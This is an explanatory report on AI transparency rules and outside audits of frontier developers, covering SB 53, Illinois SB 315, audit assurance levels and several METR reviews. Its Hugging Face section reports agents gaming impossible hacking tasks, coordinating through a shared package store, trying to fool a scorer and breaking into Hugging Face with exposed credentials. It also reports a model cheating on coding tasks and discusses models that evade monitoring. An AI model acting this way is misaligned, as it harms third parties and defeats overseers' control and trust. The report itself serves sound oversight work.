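The transparency index reprints IBM's risk scores as an example of detailed disclosure. They include 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for violence, on a scale where higher is better. But the scores are for an older model, Granite 3.0, and the researchers were assessing Granite 3.3. The newer model might be safer or less safe, so customers have no evidence that the scores describe the current product. IBM has the highest transparency score ever, so this probably happens at other companies too.

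Testing a version other than the released one is sometimes the right choice. Leading developers test for dangerous knowledge in "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide that knowledge. The results indicate what an attacker might get after defeating the safeguards, but not how the released product responds to an ordinary user, so the report needs to state which version produced each result.

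Customers may not know which version of a model they are using. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose a system for numbering and retiring versions.

### Models used inside the company

A model can pose risks before its release, and its developer may already have a more powerful one. A report published on release day obscures both possibilities. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company in the index explained how its outside testing related to internal use.

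Internal models can do damage because developers give them access to valuable systems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. They want developers to disclose what work these models do, how long they run without human direction, who can use them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

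Such disclosures carry risks. News of a powerful internal model could reveal a company's plans or push its competitors to move faster, and a detailed description of the monitoring could help an attacker or the model itself evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about, without the systems' design having to be published.

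SB 53 doesn't specify what developers' confidential summaries on internal use must say about the models.

### Unannounced changes to the rules

When a developer reports that it followed its framework, readers may assume that the framework's commitments are the same as last year's. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested this by comparing successive versions of developers' frameworks and checking whether each company disclosed the changes in its own account of the revision.

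The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the company's account did not fully identify:

silent revision rate = (unmentioned changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Companies did not clearly announce 64 percent of material changes. They failed to mention about 30 percent and gave only a partial indication of another 34 percent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

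These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as material. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no one else independently repeated Zhu's work. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could compare them, so it is less likely to be due to one unusual company.

A company can easily show what it changed in a policy by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic has done this for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. The separate framework it wrote for California includes a list of changes, but outsiders can't check the list because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions. A company can give the justification that California's SB 53 requires without listing every commitment it changed.

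### Reasons for withholding

Companies have real reasons to keep some facts private. Google told the transparency index's researchers that details of its training data could help people poison the data by planting corrupted material where the company would collect it. It also argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors and criminals work out how it builds its models. Anthropic was less specific and gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

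Trade secrecy explains some of the gaps much better than others. A score on a test of dangerous skills reveals no more about how a company built its model than a score on a mathematics test does. Yet 12 companies published capability results, while only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because high capability scores attract customers, while evidence of risk can help people who sue the company. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about training data.

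The danger of misuse is a good reason to leave out a working method for defeating a safeguard, and perhaps to avoid advertising that a model is good at designing poisons, but it doesn't justify leaving out a tester's name, a version number or the number of attempts. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft, and the researchers think companies can do this with little or no loss of security.

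IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But it estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and it probably has fewer valuable secrets to protect than the companies building the most powerful models. The three highest scorers also sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask more questions than consumers before buying.

Disclosure that a company controls can also mislead people. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this point, quoting a California policy report that called transparency alone "insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as its example.

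### The first year of SB 53

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little of companies beyond following their own rules. OpenAI denied any violation, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

The attack on Hugging Face that July led to more serious action. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. Days later, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and promised tighter isolation and more monitoring.

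OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would probably conclude that neither company's customers had been affected.

Fifteen states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the public record included only about a third of the incidents.

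SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to publish the others, since incident reports required under the law are confidential. The state is instead seeking a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation of its unfair-competition law, plus any profits from the alleged violations. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says even its subpoenas had not produced "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson asked OpenAI for comment, but the article included no reply.

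## What makes an outside review an audit

Most outside reviewers, unlike California's attorney general, cannot issue subpoenas. They see what the developer agrees to show them, so the terms of that agreement largely determine how reliable their conclusions are.

An outside review counts as an audit if the reviewer is independent of the developer, sees evidence that the public cannot, applies criteria stated in advance, and reaches a conclusion that the developer cannot edit.

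### Independence

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. When the audited company does all three, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and they want fees not to depend on the result. In other fields, a client typically becomes a concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. Auditors would find it hard to stay below that level in a market with only a handful of frontier developers.

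An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, accepts no payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access to their models and free use of them. A developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can stop inviting it to do evaluations.

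METR acknowledged this pressure in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack. Knowing that the report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents affected some of METR's judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. METR therefore passes the test on payment but not on choice or dismissal. A law that requires audits, or an insurer that commissions them, could take some of those powers away from the developer.

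### Access

With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send requests to the model and read its answers. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. Access to the organisation matters too, including its staff, incident logs and records of decisions.

A developer's private answers to an auditor's questions are harder to judge. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows both their value and their limits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind that argument, including that it had not penalised the model in training for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised in this way might learn to hide its intentions instead of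 dropping them.

Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published.

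The written answers were not public, but they were still the company's account of itself. They became much more useful once METR could question them. To meet the access condition fully, an auditor would also need to check important answers against original records or with staff the company had not prepared.

### Stated criteria

Without criteria, a reviewer can only report impressions. These criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no generally accepted set was detailed enough for frontier AI.

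A developer's own rule can be a poor criterion for an audit if its meaning is disputed. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. On the same evidence, an auditor would have found a violation under the Midas Project's reading but not under OpenAI's. The auditor would have had to decide what the framework required before looking at the test results.

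Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers write down their questions, measurements and standard for success before they see any results. This stops an auditor or developer from changing the standard afterwards, but it does not make a weak standard stronger.

### A conclusion the developer cannot edit

A developer has good reasons to see an audit before publication, since it may need to correct a factual error or remove a trade secret. Removing the secret becomes a problem when a finding depends on it.

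If an auditor finds a way to defeat the safeguard behind the developer's 99 percent refusal rate, the developer can reasonably ask the auditor to leave the method out of the public report. But the developer cannot be allowed to remove the finding that the safeguard fails, or the auditor's note that some details are missing.

If a developer can block publication, the audits it does publish can mislead readers even when nobody has altered them. Suppose an auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. A developer with such a model hires three of these auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable result. The chance of getting at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, but readers who see only that report will assume the error rate is 20 percent. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping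 for favourable auditors in this way.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can meet all four conditions and still deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express the difference. An audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor, because the levels describe confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the company's safety.

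| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Private tests of dangerous skills; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks; comparing policy with practice |
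| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen; looking for undisclosed training |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; facilities and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers |

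An AAL-1 auditor could write its own requests for malicious software, send them to the developer's model, and check whether the model refuses about 99 percent of them. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It cannot rule out concealment, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such a limited check an audit.

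At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one on sale. This can rule out carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor samples, but not a secret training run or a skilled fraud.

AAL-3 covers everything the company does and can rule out most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. The auditor still has to assume that nobody has compromised the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 drops that assumption and is meant for parties that do not trust each other at all, such as the United States and China in a safety agreement. Even at AAL-4, a party could cheat using a method that nobody had thought of.

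Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The researchers judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time because much of the necessary technology was not ready. To show that no large training run is missing from the records, an auditor has to solve the technically hard problem of accounting for how the company used its computing power. Auditors also need to examine secret models without leaking them. OpenMined's PySyft, software that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's tests, had worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but only on small systems outside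 commercial use. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has computed. The researchers thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon.

### Abstraction errors

An audit can be correct about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

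An auditor may examine the wrong product. For example, the auditor could confirm that a developer's public chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for malicious software, while the developer supplies one large customer with a version that refuses far fewer.

The configuration may also change after the audit. If the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a tool that can run code, the 99 percent figure may no longer hold, even though the model is the same.

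A model's responses can be harmful in combination even when each is safe on its own. For example, a model may refuse to write a complete piece of malicious software but help with each component when a criminal asks for them in separate conversations. Testing single requests would not reveal this problem.

Finally, an auditor may overlook a security boundary. A developer could protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

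Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who can examine only one product should state what readers would have to assume to apply the result to the rest of the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR began its review on February 11 and submitted it to Anthropic for publication clearance on March 4. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

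METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was much less satisfied with the argument for that conclusion. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour in artificial scenarios, and METR thought the model might have recognised them as tests.

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. According to the sabotage report, none thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five had originally given more worrying answers, including two who said it was already possible, and that all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected the follow-up might have pressured them.

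METR also had its own evidence that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10 percent of its attempts at a set of long programming tasks, probably over twice as often as its predecessor. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore came from the model's release before the review was complete.

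The review met the access condition for the claims METR examined. It also had stated criteria, because METR rated each claim on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. METR was unpaid but worked at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's conclusion was not fully protected, because Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic used neither power to change a major conclusion, and the only redaction led METR to reword one minor point. METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

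Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work for METR. METR has described its own role more modestly, writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

### The outside review for gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Criminals could therefore train it further to remove its safeguards or improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI did this kind of training itself to see how dangerous the model could become, and asked METR and others to review its methods. The training used so many resources that OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the tests, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which says the review took several weeks.

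The reviewers initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. They also met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI limited the review to suggested improvements to its tests that it could make within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One of METR's urgent requests was for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. The result mattered a great deal because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not outperformed experts. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate models' performance, and OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version.

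OpenAI reported in the model's card that its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. METR could not check that conclusion against a fixed standard. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but would not reveal them or explain the reasons for them.

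METR's account of the review needed OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change. The review improved OpenAI's tests, but it was advice on methods rather than an audit. It did not meet the requirements for criteria or control of the conclusion, and METR's access was too narrow to support a judgement about the model.

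### Government testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test models before release. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards.

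This access is better than most private evaluators get. In some government tests, developers have also provided internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is good evidence that early outside testing can be useful.

The institutes do not depend on fees from developers, but they answer to governments, which can dismiss their heads. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. Brundage and colleagues argue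 that auditors should be free from both commercial and political influence.

Outside evaluations usually take place under confidential contracts, so the public rarely learns how long the testers had or who could block publication. The Department of Commerce describes CAISI's work as evaluation and research. This work is not an audit because CAISI does not hold developers to stated criteria.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

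METR's inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, began after the harm had happened. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to complete in that way.

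Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they shared a store of software packages. On July 8, one agent began using it as a message board, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. They did not simply submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and reject an answer obtained by other means. OpenAI was not running that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

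On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for data stored on Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

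About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed both the research model and the unfiltered configuration of Sol used in the attack. It might also have missed the risk posed by a software store, which was harmless until hundreds of agents used it to organise.

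Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not use the main research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. METR then tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether the records included the agents that had sent them. It estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the message board's relevant activity. Other auditors could use the same method whenever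 a company selects the evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. In return, METR could tell readers if a redaction removed something important. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from gaps marked in the text. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. An auditor should be wary of such changes, because emphasis affects what readers take from a report even if the facts stay the same.

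The inquiry answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It was therefore an incident investigation, with no criteria for judging whether OpenAI had taken enough care.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* commented on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first agreed to, and the public learned far more about the attack as a result.

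| Review | Duration | Developer's control over publication | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Three weeks | Redaction and veto | Access and criteria; independence in part |
| METR on gpt-oss | Several weeks | Approval required | Independence and access in part |
| UK and US institutes | Rarely public | Rarely public | Access; independence in part |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | Redaction, with important gaps disclosed | Access; independence and protected conclusion in part |

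### Keeping up with new models

Critics can object that models change faster than anyone can audit them. Anthropic released three successors to Opus 4.6 between April and July 2026. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so by the time it ends, most customers could easily have stopped using the audited model. Developers also change filters and tools between releases, and Brundage and colleagues accept that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

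Under one proposal, an auditor would review different parts of a company at different intervals, because some change faster than others. The auditor could examine management and safety culture, which change slowly, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would lead to a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover the public service continuously and alert the auditor when, for example, someone relaxed a filter.

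Each conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or be downgraded if one of them changed. Aviation and information security already have versions of this system.

Anthropic's sabotage reports include an early form of expiry condition by stating which future models their conclusions should cover, and METR has tested those limits. METR agreed that the argument for Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1, partly because of information that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic later argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be unlikely to have dangerous goals, but METR was unwilling to draw strong reassurance from the older model because of what it had learned privately about the changes in training. Reviewers without this private information could not have made either judgement, so an expiry condition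 is of limited use unless someone with inside access keeps checking it.

METR also said the Opus 4.6 report should lapse if another major AI developer began using Claude on a large scale, because Claude might then have more opportunities for sabotage in a company with weaker safeguards. This could happen without any change to the model, and monitoring Anthropic's systems alone might not reveal it. In a later review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research, METR (2026) promised to update its opinion if the final public text differed in important ways.

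Continuous auditing is also hard to put into practice because nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an auditor has to look again. Customers would rarely have a valid audit conclusion if every adjustment to a filter invalidated it. But if small changes didn't count, they could add up without triggering a review, as they can under California's reporting rule.

AI can help auditors work faster, but it can also make their findings less reliable. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of records. METR could not rule out that the model had also been deceptive, since other copies of it had joined the attack. METR could not have done the investigation in the time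 available without AI, but it was less confident in its findings than it would be for an incident simple enough for people to examine themselves.

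## The audits that laws and agreements require

METR reviewed work by Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' consent. Starting January 1, 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York law have no such requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees the requirement as part of a broader shift from disclosure by developers to independent verification.

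### Who can be the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence". The firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. These experts don't have to be permanent staff, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Illinois will not license auditors or approve a developer's choice. If a developer hired an unqualified firm, the attorney general could argue in court that no valid audit had taken place, but only afterwards.

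Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are rules for auditing financial statements, including how to plan the work and collect evidence. They do not cover how to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, so in 2028 two competent firms could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the standard.

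A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer or one in which the developer has invested. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule also excludes a firm that sells the developer advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain from strict rules about who may do them.

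The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. This bans a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still choose another firm the year after a critical one. If the annual fee is $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' rough range for a limited audit, and the auditor expects to keep a satisfied client for five years, a critical first report could cost it $2.4 million in later fees. Illinois doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, or require developers to ever change auditors.

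The Act makes it harder to shop for a favourable opinion. A developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot legally withhold an unfavourable report and commission another. But no clause covers a developer that dismisses its auditor before the report is finished.

### Access and security limits

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. An Illinois auditor can therefore check whether a redacted paragraph contained instructions for an attack or only an embarrassing result. California's law does not assign anyone to check this.

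The access clause mentions materials but not interviews with employees or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, especially to judge how decisions are made, while a developer could reply that its documents are enough. An audit based only on documents would fall short of even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels and would leave out follow-up questions like those that led Anthropic to correct an answer to METR.

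For security, developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and keep what it learns confidential, and they may limit or ban note-taking and the copying or removal of documents. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because model secrets stored on an auditor's laptop would be a target for theft. But an auditor without notes or copies will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes, and another firm cannot easily check its work. The Act allows restrictions only to protect secrets, security and safety, but it gives the auditor no quick way to challenge one that goes too far.

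### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
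- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The auditor's description of its methods will probably be more useful to outsiders than its conclusion. The Act sets no assurance level, so one auditor might spend two weeks reading policies while another spends six months repeating tests. Readers who know what the auditor did can at least estimate how much to trust the conclusion.

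The words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor considerable discretion. For example, a developer that ran 39 of the 40 tests it promised may have substantially complied, unless the missing test was the only one that checked whether the model would help with biological weapons.

The required audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, redactions and false statements. It does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents (Section 15) or the protection of whistleblowers (Section 20). The auditor must check whether the developer's framework covers identifying and responding to incidents, but not whether the developer reported a particular incident to the state within 72 hours. This omission is strange, because outsiders have few other ways to discover an incident that a company has kept quiet.

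The audit also has no completion deadline, so a developer could hire its first auditor late in 2028 and receive the report in 2029. An auditor who started in January 2028 would have a year of Illinois transparency reports to examine, but no history of compliance with the framework duty, which begins that month. A company that later grows into the large category has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

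### How a weak framework can pass

Section 10 requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose the developer with the 99 percent refusal rate has a framework that allows a release if the model refuses 99 percent of requests for malicious software, with each request sent once. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test on the version now on sale and counted correctly. The developer passes the audit, even though an attacker who tries 100 times may have a 63 percent chance of success.

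Another developer promises to send each request 100 times but runs short of time before a release and sends each one only 50 times. Its test was still far more demanding than the first developer's, but its auditor may have to report a material deviation. A reader who compared only the two verdicts would wrongly conclude that the first developer's test was more demanding.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that expects to fail an audit can lower its promise to 50 attempts, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and pass the next one. Zhu found that companies were already weakening their frameworks before any state required audits.

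In the earlier example of two sellers, an audit helped customers because the careless developer could not pass it. Under SB 315, a careless developer can pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Customers would have to read the framework as well as the audit to tell the two sellers apart.

The Act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, as California's law does. An auditor could fail a framework that had no thresholds. It would be much harder to fail one that promised to consult outside experts "where appropriate", because the Act requires the developer to describe its approach to using them but sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

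The ban on false statements lets the auditor look beyond whether the developer followed its framework. Suppose a developer publishes a claim that its safeguards make serious cyberattacks very unlikely, while an internal memo records that its testers defeated those safeguards in an hour. Even if the developer followed every step of its framework, an auditor who reads the memo could find the public claim materially misleading, unless the good-faith exception applied. Developers that make confident claims about safety therefore face a greater risk of an adverse finding than developers that publish only vague ones.

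A promise may also be ambiguous, as OpenAI's was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If an Illinois auditor found a material deviation in such a case, it would have to explain the developer's rationale, so readers could at least see both sides.

### What the assessment of internal controls adds

An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its procedure without learning whether the procedure had any effect. If a framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, an auditor checking compliance needs only to find the approval. An auditor assessing internal controls would also ask whether the committee saw the worst test results, how much time it had to read them, and whether the chief executive could overrule it.

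SB 315 requires the auditor to examine how the developer has appointed and empowered the senior people responsible for implementation. That examination could answer questions that public documents leave open, such as who at Google DeepMind can stop a release. An auditor with access to committee minutes could also find out whether OpenAI's leaders have ever overridden the company's Safety Advisory Group.

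A developer with a weak framework and a powerless safety team could thus be found compliant and still receive a critical assessment of its controls, which makes the audit more than a check on paperwork. But the Act sets no standard that the controls have to meet, and it ties the senior staff to "such implementation", so a developer could argue that the auditor should look only at the controls for carrying out its existing promises. Even a thorough assessment would show how the company makes decisions without measuring how dangerous its models are.

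### Publication and penalties

The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the auditor's report with "appropriate redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for transparency reports. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

The summary deserves particular caution because the developer writes it. A developer could begin with the finding of substantial compliance and mention a serious weakness near the end. Readers can check the summary against the report, except where the developer has removed the relevant passage.

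State officials may face the same problem. Illinois entitles its emergency management agency and attorney general to the report "with redactions", and exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some full copies, perhaps through a lawsuit, but the audit clause does not automatically give them one. A confidentiality agreement may also bind the auditor. SB 315 does not guarantee auditors the freedom METR had to tell readers if OpenAI removed something important from its Hugging Face report.

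A bad audit result carries no automatic penalty. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, delay a release or withdraw a model. But the attorney general can use the report as evidence that the developer broke its framework or made a false statement. The attorney general can then ask a court to penalise the developer. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for every violation after that. A developer that has no audit done faces the same maximum penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

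These amounts are small for the companies involved. Three million dollars is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to require an audit. The first penalty is no higher than Brundage and colleagues' starting estimate for a moderate-assurance audit, so a developer that thought only about money might see little reason to pay for a thorough one. A signed, public report of a violation may deter developers more than the penalties do, since customers and injured people's lawyers can read it.

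### Other approaches in New York and California

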